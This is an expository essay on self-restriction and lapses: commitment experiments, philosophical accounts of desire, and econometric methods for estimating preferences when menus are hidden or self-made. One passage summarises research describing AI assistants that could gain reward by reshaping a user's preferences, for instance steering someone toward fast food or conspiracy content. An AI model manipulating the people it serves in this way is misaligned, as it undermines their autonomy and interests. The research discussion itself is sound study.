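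People can become less willing to restrict themselves as they learn more about their self-control problems. Carrera and colleagues told some gym members how often they had gone in the past and that members tended to overestimate their future visits. This made them more aware of their self-control problems, and fewer of them accepted contracts to go more often, perhaps because they realised they would miss the target and lose the $80. Some people who refuse a contract may therefore understand their problem better than those who accept.

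People who prefer to keep their options open may still have a self-control problem. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, asks why people who say they care about privacy give away personal data so readily. In his experiment, people preferred flexibility to committing in advance, and he concludes that they are mainly uncertain about what will happen to their data rather than tempted to give it away. But someone who values flexibility because she is uncertain may also face a temptation she doesn't foresee.

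### Pawnshop borrowers who turned down instalments

Researchers can find out whether people who refuse a restriction would have benefited from it only by imposing it on some of them. DiTraglia and colleagues did this with about 4,500 pawnshop customers in Mexico City. In a typical loan there, the borrower hands over gold, receives 70 per cent of its value, and has three months to repay at 7 per cent interest a month. The borrower can pay at any time, but anyone who hasn't repaid in full by the end loses the gold and any money already paid. At the lender in the study, 44 per cent of loans end this way. On average, borrowers estimate a 92 per cent chance of getting their property back.

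DiTraglia and colleagues gave some borrowers the usual contract and required others to pay in three monthly instalments, with a 2 per cent fee on any late instalment. They let a third group choose between the contracts, and only 11 per cent chose instalments. Yet requiring instalments cut the default rate by 7.7 percentage points, or 17.5 per cent, and reduced borrowers' financial costs by 19 per cent.

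Requiring instalments saved borrowers who would have refused them an average of 192 pesos each, or 6.8 per cent of the loan. DiTraglia and colleagues estimated this by comparing borrowers who had to pay in instalments with those who had a choice. About 11 per cent of each group would choose instalments, and these people pay in instalments either way. If having a choice doesn't itself change how people repay, any difference in average costs must therefore come from the other 89 per cent. Dividing the difference by 0.89 gives the average effect on them.

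An average could hide many people who lost money. DiTraglia and colleagues used borrowers' survey answers to predict the effect on different kinds of people, and estimated that costs would rise for only about 1 per cent of borrowers. Without these predictions, they can show only that at least 28 per cent would save money, which is still well over twice the share who chose instalments.

Impatience is an unlikely reason for refusing, since borrowers would need discount rates above 1,000 per cent to prefer the usual contract. The savings also remain after allowing for travel costs, the personal value of the pawned items and the need for ready cash. DiTraglia and colleagues suspect that overconfident borrowers refused because they didn't think they were at risk. However, neither overconfidence nor impatience, as measured in their survey, predicted who chose instalments. Regular due dates may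 also help people who are simply forgetful. The experiment shows that many borrowers refused a restriction that would have saved them money, but not that they had a self-control problem.

DiTraglia and colleagues contrast their results with a study of American payday loans by Allcott and colleagues, in which borrowers made the opposite mistake. Those borrowers wanted an incentive to avoid borrowing again, but it was less effective than they expected. They still predicted their future borrowing fairly accurately, with an average error of 4 percentage points.

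Money provides a common measure of whether a restriction helped in the pawnshop, but there is no such measure for food. Sadoff and colleagues estimated the effect of making all their customers keep their original orders. Judged by the preferences customers showed when ordering, 29 per cent of baskets would improve and 14 per cent would get worse. Judged by the preferences they showed at the door, 15 per cent would improve and 28 per cent would get worse.

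## Which choice should count, the limit or the lapse?

More data wouldn't settle which of Sadoff and colleagues' two answers about the grocery orders is right. An observer who knew everything about a restriction and the lapse that broke it would still have to decide which to act on when trying to help.

Four people each set themselves a limit and later break it. Karl wants to stop smoking. He hides his cigarettes in the attic on Sunday, and on Wednesday he climbs up and smokes one. Lucy has anorexia and allows herself much less food than she needs, but one evening she eats a full dinner. Miriam vowed at sixteen never to drink alcohol. At forty she still believes in God but no longer thinks he minds wine, and she drinks a glass at her sister's wedding. Nils blocks all video sites on his computer from nine to five, then overrides the block to watch a training video for his job.

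A log would show a restriction followed by a lapse in all four cases. But most people would probably side with Karl's restriction, Lucy's dinner and Miriam's glass of wine, and would tell Nils to keep a looser version of his block. A theory of which choice counts should either match these judgments or explain why they are wrong.

### Wanting to want something

The usual argument for the restriction starts from a distinction in Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. If a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, Frankfurt calls this a *second-order volition*.

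Harry Frankfurt describes three people addicted to the same drug, who all take it every time. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. The wanton addict may have the same two desires but doesn't care which wins. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore it if it faded. An observer who only saw them take the drug could not tell them apart. But the unwilling addict tries everything he can think of to resist, so the restrictions he places on himself could distinguish him from the other two.

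Frankfurt was writing about free will and what makes someone a person, not about how to help people. To conclude from his account that Karl's restriction should count, we have to add three claims, each open to objection: that hiding the cigarettes expresses a second-order volition, that this volition shows which desire is really his, and that helping Karl means helping him act on that desire.

People can restrict themselves without having a second-order volition. Frankfurt accepts that a wanton can reason well about how to get what he wants. A wanton smoker who was short of money might hide his cigarettes to make them last, without caring which of his desires moved him. People can also stop themselves from acting on a desire they are glad to have. Frankfurt imagines a physician who wants to crave a drug so that he can understand his addicted patients, but who doesn't want to take it. The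 physician might sensibly make sure he can't take the drug, and an observer who inferred that he wanted to get rid of the craving would be wrong. As the gym experiments showed, people also sometimes accept restrictions by mistake.

Suppose Karl does have a second-order volition not to act on his desire to smoke. For Frankfurt, he thereby identifies with his desire to abstain, and can say that the craving moves him against his will. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, replies that a second-order volition is just one more desire, and that adding it doesn't explain why it should prevail over the others. Karl might be as indifferent to his second-order desires as the wanton is to his first-order ones, and a third-order desire would raise the same question. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, traces the problem to two meanings of "higher". A second-order desire is higher in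 that it is about another desire, but this doesn't explain why it should have more authority.

Frankfurt had foreseen that the levels of desire might go on for ever. He answered that a person can identify with a desire so decisively that no question about further levels remains. If Karl wants without reservation to act on his desire to abstain, he needn't ask whether he wants to want this. Watson thinks this reply either stops the series arbitrarily or gives up the theory, because the commitment, rather than the levels, now explains what makes a desire the person's own. In his view, people usually commit themselves directly to a course of action. Karl first asks himself whether to smoke, not which of his desires he would like to act on. Scanlon notes that in later articles Frankfurt himself asked which higher-order attitudes a person identifies with wholeheartedly.

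Frankfurt's description of inner conflict still holds after Watson's objection, but we can no longer assume that the restriction must count because it comes from a higher level.

It is also doubtful that satisfying a desire would help someone just because the desire is really his. Frankfurt says that people may form second-order volitions without serious thought about what is at stake. They may also form harmful ones. Lucy may wholeheartedly want her desire to restrict food to override her hunger. Her desires would then have the same structure as the unwilling addict's, with hunger in place of the craving.

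### Valuing and desiring

Watson distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. He takes a person's values to be the principles and ends that they would describe, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as part of a good and defensible life. Someone can desire a thing without valuing it at all, like Watson's squash player who, while losing badly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. More often, people value what they desire, but less than the strength of the desire would suggest. Karl may think that a cigarette after dinner is worth something, but less than his health.

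People can differ in how much they lose by the same restriction. Watson contrasts a man who sees some value in sex but more in celibacy with a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil. If both abstain, only the first believes he is giving something up. An observer who sees only that they abstain will not know about this difference.

Watson also discusses desires that colour a person's judgement while they last. On Wednesday, Karl may sincerely say that the cigarette is worth it, although he disagreed on Tuesday and will disagree again on Thursday. Watson suggests that, in a calm moment, such a person will probably regret having been influenced and think they should guard against such desires. An observer can therefore compare what Karl says on Wednesday with what he says before and after. If the earlier and later answers agree with each other, they count in favour of the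 restriction, whatever level of desire it came from.

A restriction can fail the same test. In another of Watson's examples, someone's upbringing has left them with an aversion to divorce, although they no longer see any reason to stay married. The aversion resembles a value because it comes with guilt and phrases like "divorce is wicked", but it no longer reflects what the person thinks. Miriam's reluctance to drink may be like this.

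The test is hard to apply using behaviour alone. Watson acknowledges that valuing something partly means being disposed to pursue it, so actions don't neatly separate values from desires. Observers have to ask people what they value, then judge which answers were calm and honest. Lucy's illness may affect her judgement for years, leaving no clear "before" and "after" to compare.

### Lapses as a way of finding out

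Frankfurt and Watson mostly discuss people who know where they stand, or could say if asked. In *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical paper on the algorithms that choose what people see online, Brown (2026) treats finding out where one stands as a separate part of being authentic.

The other part, which Brown takes from Frankfurt, is acting on the desires one endorses. Here Brown favors the restriction. On this view, people's second-order desires make up who they really are, even when they fail to act on them, so someone who gives in to a bad habit is not being themselves. Brown doesn't address Watson's objection, but describes second-order desires as those that people reflectively endorse. Frankfurt required less than reflective endorsement, and this stronger requirement brings Brown's view close to Watson's.

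Brown also doubts that much of what platforms record should count as choice. Someone may stop at a video for twelve seconds because they like it, because it caught their eye, because they hate it, or because their spouse started talking to them. If that person had resolved to avoid such videos, a log would show a lapse in all four cases, including the one where they were listening to their spouse and not watching.

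But people can also learn what they want from things they stumble on. Brown describes the journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. If she had limited her recommendations to what she already knew she wanted, she might never have seen those series. Brown therefore sees a tension between giving people more control over recommendations and helping them discover what they want. Miriam might similarly learn from her lapse, the glass of wine, that the vow no longer matters to her.

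She might also learn the wrong thing. Brown imagines a progressive Muslim whose platform shows her conservative religious content because of her neighbourhood. She concludes that she behaves like a conservative, and sees less of her conservative relatives as a result. Similarly, Karl might conclude from one cigarette that he never really wanted to stop. If a person now says a lapse was revealing, an observer should check what they are basing this on before siding with the lapse.

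### Going only by what choices agree on

Economists have looked for a method that avoids judging which desires are authentic. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose ranking one option above another only if the person's choices never conflict about them. The observer treats $x$ as better for a person than $y$ if the person *unambiguously chooses* $x$ over $y$, written $xP^*y$, which roughly means that they never choose $y$ when $x$ is available. Ana never takes crisps when she can have nuts, so by this standard nuts are better for her.

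Now suppose Karl can decide on Sunday whether he will smoke on Wednesday, and he chooses to abstain. On Wednesday he gets to choose again, and he smokes. The observer's conclusion depends on which of these choices they count as evidence.

| Choices the observer admits | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Sunday's and Wednesday's | Neither option ranks above the other |
| Sunday's only | Abstaining is better for Karl |
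| Wednesday's only | Smoking is better for Karl |

How often Karl chose each option makes no difference. If he chose to abstain on 99 Sundays and smoked on one Wednesday, the observer still could not rank the two options. Bernheim and Rangel describe $P^*$ as the most discerning criterion that never overrules choice, and ranking abstaining above smoking would overrule what Karl chose on Wednesday.

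The method can support more conclusions when there are other options. Suppose Karl could also smoke the whole packet. On Sunday he ranks smoking nothing first, one cigarette second and the packet last. On Wednesday he swaps the first two. The observer still can't rank one cigarette against none, but can conclude that both are better for Karl than the packet. If on Wednesday he instead ranked the packet above nothing, with one cigarette still first, the observer could conclude only that one cigarette is better for him than the packet.

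In the working-paper version, Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the method cannot settle every comparison, and say that it lends itself to "principled refinements". To reach a verdict on Karl, an observer has to exclude either Sunday's choice or Wednesday's, and needs a reason other than disapproval of what he chose. One possible reason is that he misunderstood his options. The observer could exclude Wednesday's choice if Karl had thought the packet held nicotine-free cigarettes, but he knew what he was smoking. Excluding the choice because he had a craving assumes that choices made under a craving don't count, which is the point in dispute.

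Letting a single contrary choice rule out a ranking is also risky when people choose partly at random. Suppose someone prefers nuts to crisps by five units and follows the softmax rule with $\beta$ at 1. They take crisps on only 0.7 per cent of evenings, but over a year there is a 91 per cent chance that they do so at least once. After that, the observer can no longer rank nuts above crisps, and will lose more rankings the longer they watch.

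Agreement among choices may not be enough either. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person who consistently chooses whatever makes them least happy, perhaps because of a mental problem or a bad rule of thumb. The person's choices never conflict, so a ranking fits them, but that ranking is the reverse of what would be good for the person.

### Leaving people the opportunity

Robert Sugden, another economist, thinks the search for the right preference is a mistake. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he criticises behavioural economists for assuming that each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, which psychological errors keep the person from acting on. If that were so, an adviser should correct for the errors and satisfy the underlying preferences. Sugden sees no good psychological evidence that this inner agent exists. Karl may simply want different things on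 Sunday and Wednesday, with no truer preference underneath.

He proposes judging economic arrangements by how much opportunity people have to get whatever they turn out to want and are willing to pay for. Under this standard, Karl can regard both choices as his own, and nobody else has to decide which one was authentic.

Someone can doubt that people have a complete set of inner preferences and still think some of their choices reflect their values better than others. Watson's comparison only requires Karl to give the same answer about smoking on Tuesday and Thursday, even if his other preferences are inconsistent.

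A more serious difficulty is that people do try to restrict their own options. Schelling's traveller would have paid extra to have the television disconnected, so it would be odd to tell him that he was better off with it. Sugden has questioned how many people want restrictions on unhealthy choices, and the noise in measured demand for commitment gives him some support. But Toussaert found people who would pay to make a tempting story unavailable, even though they correctly predicted that they would resist it.

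A defender of opportunity can answer that the chance to buy a restriction is an opportunity too. A shop could sell Karl both cigarettes and a box with a timed lock. But someone still has to decide whether the lock can be opened early. If it can, Karl has no way on Sunday to make sure he won't smoke on Wednesday, and if it can't, he can't get his cigarettes on Wednesday when he wants them. More opportunity on one day means less on the other, so a designer who wants to maximise opportunity still has to choose between the limit and the lapse.

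### The four people again

Karl is the easiest case for anyone who sides with restrictions. Frankfurt's account supports keeping the cigarettes hidden if Karl wants his desire to abstain to win, and Watson's does if he regrets the lapse by Thursday. Bernheim and Rangel's method doesn't settle which choice counts unless the observer excludes the lapse. The best reason to exclude it is that the craving temporarily changed Karl's judgement, but that reason comes from Watson, not from the choices themselves. Sugden's approach would let Karl buy both the cigarettes and the lock, but it doesn't settle what to do when he asks for the key.

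All three approaches do badly with Lucy. Frankfurt's account supports her restriction if she is wholehearted about it. Under Bernheim and Rangel's method, her one full dinner prevents any ranking. If her illness had been so complete that she never ate that dinner, her choices would all agree, and the observer would have to conclude that eating too little was better for her. An observer could exclude her restrictions because anorexia distorts how people see their bodies, but the evidence for that is medical rather than drawn from her choices. More opportunity doesn't help much either, since she can already eat dinner. Anyone who wants to help her needs some view of what is good for her that doesn't come from her choices.

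Miriam's vow shows what she wanted at sixteen. Frankfurt's account doesn't bind her to it, because she may no longer have the volition it expressed. The observer then has to find out what she wants now, and the fact that she never withdrew the vow is weak evidence. Bernheim and Rangel's method again gives no answer while both choices count. The observer can't exclude the vow merely for being old, because every limit is older than the lapse that breaks it. Watson's test works better, because Miriam can calmly say that she sees no reason for the vow. Sugden's approach also works well, because it leaves her free to drink without having to justify it.

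Nils's restriction and lapse came from the same aim. He wanted to keep distractions from interrupting his work, and the training video was work. In Frankfurt's terms, he broke his rule but acted consistently with his second-order volition. An observer using Bernheim and Rangel's method could separate videos for fun from videos for work, and the two choices would no longer conflict. As with Sen's diner and the last apple, the observer has to know which distinctions matter to the person. Sugden would presumably let Nils change the settings, which is all he needs. But if Nils starts watching football at lunchtime, the observer has to ask whether he meant to block that too.

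### When the helper can change the person

So far, the observer has had no influence on whether people keep their limits. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), considers helpers that have such influence. In its opening example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat more healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food.

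An assistant that counts the lapse rather than the limit has an incentive to cause lapses. Carroll and colleagues represent what Alice wants by a reward function that can change, partly in response to what the assistant does. If the assistant learns to maximise her satisfaction as she judges it at each moment, it may do better by changing her preferences than by serving them. For example, it might soothe her worries about her health until she enjoys fast food without guilt. In a simpler example, a system shows conspiracy theories to a man who doesn't want to see them. The first showing counts as −100 by his original preferences, but it changes them so that each later showing counts as +100. After three showings the total is +100, so the system gains by changing his preferences.

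Going by the original preferences has a different drawback. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user wants while he still approves of his unhealthy thought patterns. It might keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again later may not help, because by then the chatbot may have reinforced his old views. Similarly, an assistant that went by Miriam's original vow would still be steering her away from wine at forty.

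Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences to serve. They find that every rule can either reward undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. Their examples are small and artificial, but they are enough to show that each rule can fail. They also assume that the system already knows all of the person's possible preferences, so better knowledge of those preferences would not solve the problem.

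Carroll and colleagues point out that telling a different story about an example can reverse people's judgement of it without changing the mathematics. For example, Karl and Miriam each prefer abstaining at first and indulging later, and a model that contains only those two preferences gives no reason to treat them differently. They differ in why they changed and what they think of the change. The model cannot directly include this, because its reward functions evaluate events, not changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models could let people evaluate such changes. Alice could then object in advance to becoming someone who no longer cares about her health. But the later Alice might approve of the change, which would again raise Watson's question about which attitude has authority.

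The most cautious of the eight rules resembles Bernheim and Rangel's method. The assistant may act only if the result would be at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. In many situations, the only option this permits is doing nothing. But if the assistant does nothing when Alice asks for fast food, it refuses her request, as she originally instructed. The rule would therefore enforce her restriction, although nothing in it justifies giving the restriction more weight than the lapse.

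## What can be recovered when menus are hidden or depend on tastes?

Carroll and colleagues' assistant already knew all of Alice's possible preferences, but an observer who starts from purchase records has to estimate them. Econometricians have developed some methods for doing this when the observer can't see the menu, and others for when the observer can see the menu but it depends on people's tastes. Ben's cupboard is a hard test for any of these methods because it presents both problems.

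### Adding up over possible menus

One way to deal with a hidden menu is to consider every menu the person might have had. Manski (1977), in *The structure of random utility models*, wrote the probability of choosing option $i$ as a sum over menus:

$$P(i) = \sum_{C \ni i} P(i \mid C)\, Q(C)$$

Here $Q(C)$ is the probability that the person faces menu $C$, and $P(i \mid C)$ is the probability that they choose $i$ from it, which the softmax rule can supply.

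Suppose someone always has nuts at home and eats crisps on 20 per cent of evenings, but we don't know how often they have crisps at home. If the crisps are always there, this person prefers nuts by about 1.4 units. But someone with Ben's tastes, who takes crisps 73 per cent of the time when they are available, would produce the same record by having them at home on 27 per cent of evenings. However long the record is, we can estimate only the product of the probability that crisps are available and the probability that the person chooses them when they are.

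To separate them, the researcher needs other information about the menus. Barseghyan and colleagues mention a study of coffee sales that used a survey of which brands people had heard of, and a study of vending machines that used regular stock checks. In Ben's case, a daily photograph of his cupboard would provide this information.

The sum also has many terms. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020) point out in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity* that the number of possible menus grows exponentially with the number of products. Twenty snacks can form more than a million menus.

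Most applied work assumes that people's unobserved tastes don't affect which menus they get, which is a more serious problem when people make their own menus. Suppose half the people in a town have Ana's tastes and keep crisps at home on half of all evenings, perhaps for guests. The other half have Ben's tastes and have crisps at home on a tenth of evenings. A researcher who knows that crisps are in the house on 30 per cent of evenings overall, and treats this as unrelated to taste, will estimate that people eat crisps 22 per cent of the time when they have them. If every home had crisps, people would actually eat them about 43 per cent of the time.

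### Assuming only a minimum menu size

Barseghyan and colleagues drop this assumption. Their main model allows menus to depend on preferences in any way, as long as every menu has at least a certain number of options, which the researcher knows.

Suppose there are three snacks and every cupboard holds at least two of them. Each person then has their first or second choice, so nobody has to eat their least favourite. If 60 per cent of people eat nuts, at most 40 per cent can rank nuts last.

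More generally, if there are $n$ options and every menu has at least $m$ of them, each person chooses one of their $n-m+1$ favourites. For any group of options $K$, this means that

$$\Pr(\text{choice is in } K) \le \Pr(\text{at least one of the top } n-m+1 \text{ options is in } K)$$

The researcher tries possible distributions of tastes and discards any that break one of these inequalities. Barseghyan and colleagues prove that the remaining distributions are exactly those that could have produced the data. Usually more than one remains, so the distribution of tastes is only partially identified.

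For snacks, the range of preferences that fit the observed choices can be very wide. Suppose 60 per cent of people eat nuts, 30 per cent apples and 10 per cent crisps. Everyone might rank crisps first, if the 90 per cent who ate something else had no crisps at home. Or nobody might, if those who ate crisps had run out of something they liked better. The observer no longer concludes that Ben dislikes crisps, but learns almost nothing about how much he likes them.

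Even these weak bounds depend on everyone having at least two snacks to choose from. If as many as 20 per cent of people might have only one snack at home, then up to 60 per cent could rank nuts last, because a third of those who ate nuts might have had nothing else. People who restrict their own options may well leave themselves only one, so an observer often can't assume that self-made menus contain at least two.

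### Missing deductibles

Barseghyan and colleagues get more informative results from car insurance, where a single attitude to risk determines how a household ranks all its options. They studied 111,890 American households that bought collision cover from one insurer between 1998 and 2007. Each household chose a *deductible*, the amount it would pay out of its own pocket after an accident. The insurer offered deductibles of $100, $200, $250, $500 and $1,000, but some sales agents may have quoted only a few of these. Some households may also have disregarded the highest deductibles because they couldn't have paid them after an accident.

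Economists who assume that every household considered all five deductibles tend to find that people are implausibly afraid of risk. A household that chooses a $500 deductible looks cautious if it turned down $1,000, but it might not have considered $1,000. Barseghyan and colleagues assumed that each household considered at least three of the five, the highest minimum that fits their data. They estimated that the average household would pay between $62 and $307, on top of the expected loss of $100, to avoid a 10 per cent chance of losing $1,000. The data are also consistent with at least a quarter of households being practically indifferent to risk.

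A specific assumption about how menus form narrows the range to a few dollars. If each household's menu is drawn at random, independently of its attitude to risk, the estimate is between $115 and $117. If menus are still independent of attitude to risk but some deductibles are more likely to appear than others, the estimate is between $211 and $216. The precision comes largely from the assumption, and the two estimates differ by nearly $100.

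Barseghyan and colleagues also estimate that at least 76 per cent of households must have considered fewer than five deductibles. They had to assume that the size of a household's menu is unrelated to its attitude to risk, though the menu's contents may be related to it. One reason for the high figure is the popularity of the $200 deductible. Lowering the deductible from $250 to $200 raised the premium by as much as lowering it from $200 to $100. A household willing to pay that much for $50 of extra cover should be willing to pay it again for another $100. Yet 15.2 per cent chose $200, more than chose $100 and $250 combined. This makes sense if many households didn't consider one of those two.

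They might also have misunderstood the prices. In the model, missing options explain almost everything that doesn't fit its theory of risk, so the 76 per cent is only as reliable as that theory. When Barseghyan and colleagues added moderate random noise to households' choices, the bounds remained informative. With noise half as large as the typical price difference between neighbouring deductibles, the data could no longer rule out that all households were indifferent to risk.

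They also simulated households whose tastes determined their menus. The more cautious half considered only the lowest deductibles and the other half only the highest. The bounds still included the true values but became wider, especially when menus were short. Barseghyan and colleagues suggest that this is because the cautious households can't switch to high deductibles when premiums rise, so nobody sees what price would persuade them to take the risk. An observer has the same problem with Ben, because a price cut on crisps doesn't change what he eats in the evening when he has none in the house.

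### Using past purchases as a partial menu

Under the softmax rule, a third option never changes the odds between two others, so a researcher can leave out options that the person had and still compare the rest correctly. The error comes from including options that the person didn't have.

Crawford and colleagues avoid guessing the whole menu by building a *sufficient set* from options the person has chosen, because anything a person bought must have been available. If Ben eats nuts on 20 evenings and apples on 10, the observer compares only those two and estimates that he prefers nuts by about 0.7 units. Crisps don't enter the calculation, so the observer draws no conclusion about them.

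Guevara, in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, found a mistake in the original method. Suppose Ben eats nuts on Monday and an apple on Tuesday. The original method compared this with three alternatives, including nuts on both days. But if he had eaten nuts on both days, the set inferred from his choices would have contained only nuts, and the observer would never have made the comparison. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022), in *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, fixed this by comparing only sequences of choices that would have produced the same set. In Ben's case, that leaves only an apple on Monday and nuts on Tuesday as an alternative. If nuts were cheaper on Monday, the order of his choices is some evidence that he responds to price.

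They applied the corrected method to chocolate bars that people bought outside the home. The average effect of price was −1.74 when they assumed that everyone considered every bar, −0.78 when they included only bars that the person had bought before, and −0.60 when they included only bars that the person had bought in the past year. The estimated effect of advertising also depended on the assumed menu. A typical increase in advertising raised the value of a bar by 52.5 pence with the full menu, nearly the average price of 58 pence, and by 25.9 pence with only the past year's purchases.

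Using past purchases works for Ben only as long as he never eats crisps. Suppose he eats some at a friend's house on the tenth evening and nuts at home on the other 29. The method then treats crisps as available on the last 20 evenings and counts each one as a refusal, which is the same error as assuming a full cupboard. The same thing happens when people give something up. A person who bought crisps every week until January and then cleared the cupboard will seem to have lost the taste for them.

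A shorter purchase history reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Crawford and colleagues also suggest comparing estimates from longer and shorter histories, since a large difference is a sign that the longer one includes options the person no longer had. An observer could use this comparison to look for restrictions that began partway through the record, but the estimates could also differ because the person's tastes changed.

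Pooling people's choices creates another problem. Only people who have eaten both crisps and nuts contribute to the comparison between them. This leaves out people like Ben, who never have crisps at home, so the result mostly describes people who are content to keep crisps in the house. Crawford and colleagues say that their methods don't cover menus that depend on unobserved tastes.

### Changing the menu without changing tastes

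Researchers who can't see menus sometimes look for an *instrument*, something that changes people's menus but not their tastes. If it leads more people to buy a product, the change in menus must be the reason. Barseghyan and colleagues describe several examples. Researchers studying computer sales assumed that advertising affects which computers people know about but not how much they like them. Researchers studying English hospitals assumed that distance affects which hospitals a doctor offers but not which of them the patient prefers. In *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, Wang (2026) mentions that Agarwal and Somaini combine instruments for menus with instruments that change only preferences.

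These assumptions are debatable even when someone else sets the menu. Patients may well care how far they have to travel, and Crawford and colleagues allow advertising to affect both how much people value a chocolate bar and whether they consider it.

When people set their own menus, an instrument is much harder to find. Ben might clear his cupboard after a warning from his doctor, a New Year's resolution or an article about salt. Each changes his menu but could also change how much he enjoys crisps. Even if his taste stays the same, his reason for clearing the cupboard is related to that taste.

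An outside event, such as the earthquake that shut the Japanese tobacco factory, avoids this problem. But we would learn nothing about Ben's evenings from an event that removed crisps from the shops, because his menu at home would stay the same. Someone would have to add crisps. Suppose a manufacturer puts a free bag through randomly chosen letterboxes. Ben's tastes don't affect whether he receives one, but he can still throw it away before the evening. An observer who assumes that the bag was on his evening menu will count this as a refusal.

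### Sushi, pizza and a restaurant nobody orders from

Wang, an economist, shows that seeing every menu doesn't solve these problems if tastes affect who gets which menu.

In his example, a food-delivery platform lists a sushi restaurant, Aki, and a pizzeria, Bella Napoli. Half the users prefer Aki and half prefer Bella Napoli. A third restaurant, Chiyo, then joins, selling expensive sushi that nobody orders online. The platform shows Chiyo to the users it expects to be most interested, so sushi lovers see all three restaurants 90 per cent of the time and pizza lovers see all three 10 per cent of the time. Otherwise, users see only Aki and Bella Napoli.

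Out of 100 users, 50 see the longer list, and 45 of them are sushi lovers who order from Aki. The other 50 see the shorter list, and 5 of them order from Aki. Aki's share is therefore 0.9 with Chiyo on the list and 0.1 without it. Chiyo has no effect on anyone's order, so Aki's share would be 0.5 if the platform showed either list to everyone. An analyst might wrongly conclude from the difference in shares that Chiyo's high prices make Aki look like a bargain.

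Wang proves that when menus may depend on tastes, an increase in one option's share when another option is added can never be evidence against rational choice, although economists usually treat it as such. Any table showing how many people saw each menu and what they chose could arise if everyone ranked the option they chose above all the others, and the people in each row happened to get that row's menu. Everyone would then have chosen their favourite.

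This result applies to comparisons between different people. If one person with stable tastes chooses inconsistently from several menus, a fixed ranking still can't explain those choices. But a researcher who compares homes with and without crisps can't use differences in what people eat as evidence that anyone is irrational, or that having crisps at home changes anyone's preferences.

### Bounds from menu frequencies

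Although the data can't test rationality here, Wang shows that they still put limits on how many people would choose each option if everyone had the same menu. The researcher has to know what share of people saw each menu as well as what they chose. If 90 per cent of those who see the longer list order from Aki, that is informative when half of all users see the list, but less so when only 2 per cent do, because those orders then come from 1.8 per cent of users.

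Let $d(B,x)$ be the share of all people who saw menu $B$ and chose $x$ from it. The share who would choose $a$ if everyone faced menu $A$, written $\rho^*(a \mid A)$, must satisfy

$$\sum_{B \supseteq A} d(B,a) \;\le\; \rho^*(a \mid A) \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{B \ni a}\; \sum_{\substack{b \in A \cap B \\ b \ne a}} d(B,b)$$

The lower bound counts people who chose $a$ from a menu that included everything in $A$, since they would also choose it from $A$. The upper bound excludes people who chose another option in $A$ when $a$ was also on their menu. No method can narrow this range without further assumptions.

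With only Aki and Bella Napoli on the list, the lower bound for Aki is 5 + 45 = 50 per cent. The upper bound is also 50 per cent, because the other 50 per cent chose Bella Napoli when Aki was available, so the researcher recovers the true share exactly. With all three restaurants on the list, Aki's share is between 45 and 50 per cent, so adding Chiyo can't have increased it. Chiyo's share could be anything from zero to 50 per cent, since everyone who saw the shorter list might have preferred Chiyo.

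The data also show that the platform was steering people. Those who would order from Aki had at least a 90 per cent chance of seeing the longer list, while only half of all users saw it.

The bounds are much less helpful for self-made menus, because the option missing from many of them is the one the observer wants to know about. Suppose an observer looks into 100 people's cupboards and finds that 60 hold only nuts and 40 hold nuts and crisps. Of the 40 people with both, 30 eat nuts and 10 eat crisps. If all 100 had both, the number eating crisps would be between 10 and 70. The range is this wide because the observer can't tell whether the 60 people without crisps would have chosen them. In the sushi example, every user saw both Aki and Bella Napoli, so the researcher could compare those two exactly.

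An observer could narrow the range by assuming that people with no crisps at home would be at least as likely to eat them as people who keep them. The lower bound would then rise from 10 to 25. The assumption would be reasonable if all 60 were like Ben, but some are probably like Ana and have no crisps because they don't want any.

### Comparing several markets

Wang can replace the ranges with exact answers if the same platform operates in several markets with different tastes. He must assume that the platform uses the same rule everywhere to decide who sees which menu, and that a person's chance of seeing a menu depends only on what they would choose from it. Two people who would both order from Aki when shown a given list must be equally likely to see that list, however they rank the other restaurants.

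Let $\gamma(A,a)$ be the chance that someone who would choose $a$ from menu $A$ sees that menu. In market $m$, the observed share is then a product:

$$d_m(A,a) = \gamma(A,a)\,\rho^*_m(a \mid A)$$

Tastes differ between markets but $\gamma$ doesn't, which lets the researcher separate the two. In Wang's first market, 5 per cent of all users see the shorter list and order from Aki, and 45 per cent see it and order from Bella Napoli. In his second market, the figures are 6 and 36 per cent. If everyone in a market saw the shorter list, the two restaurants' shares would add up to 1. Writing $x$ and $y$ for the reciprocals of the two unknown chances gives

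$$0.05x + 0.45y = 1, \qquad 0.06x + 0.36y = 1$$

The only solution is $x = 10$ and $y = 10/9$. People who prefer Aki therefore see the shorter list 10 per cent of the time, and those who prefer Bella Napoli see it 90 per cent of the time. In the second market, 60 per cent of people prefer Aki (0.06 × 10), though Aki received only about 14 per cent of the orders from people who saw the shorter list.

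For a menu of three restaurants, the researcher needs at least three markets, and tastes must differ enough between markets for the equations to have only one solution. The researcher can also check the answers. For example, if $\gamma$ comes out negative or above 1, at least one assumption is wrong, though this check doesn't show which one.

Wang argues that the second assumption suits businesses, because a platform or salesperson often chooses what to show people by predicting what they will buy. It doesn't suit people who choose their own menus. Given nuts and crisps, Ben and Carla would both take crisps, so a shop that wants to sell crisps has the same reason to show them to both. But at home, Carla keeps crisps because she would eat them, while Ben keeps none because he would eat them.

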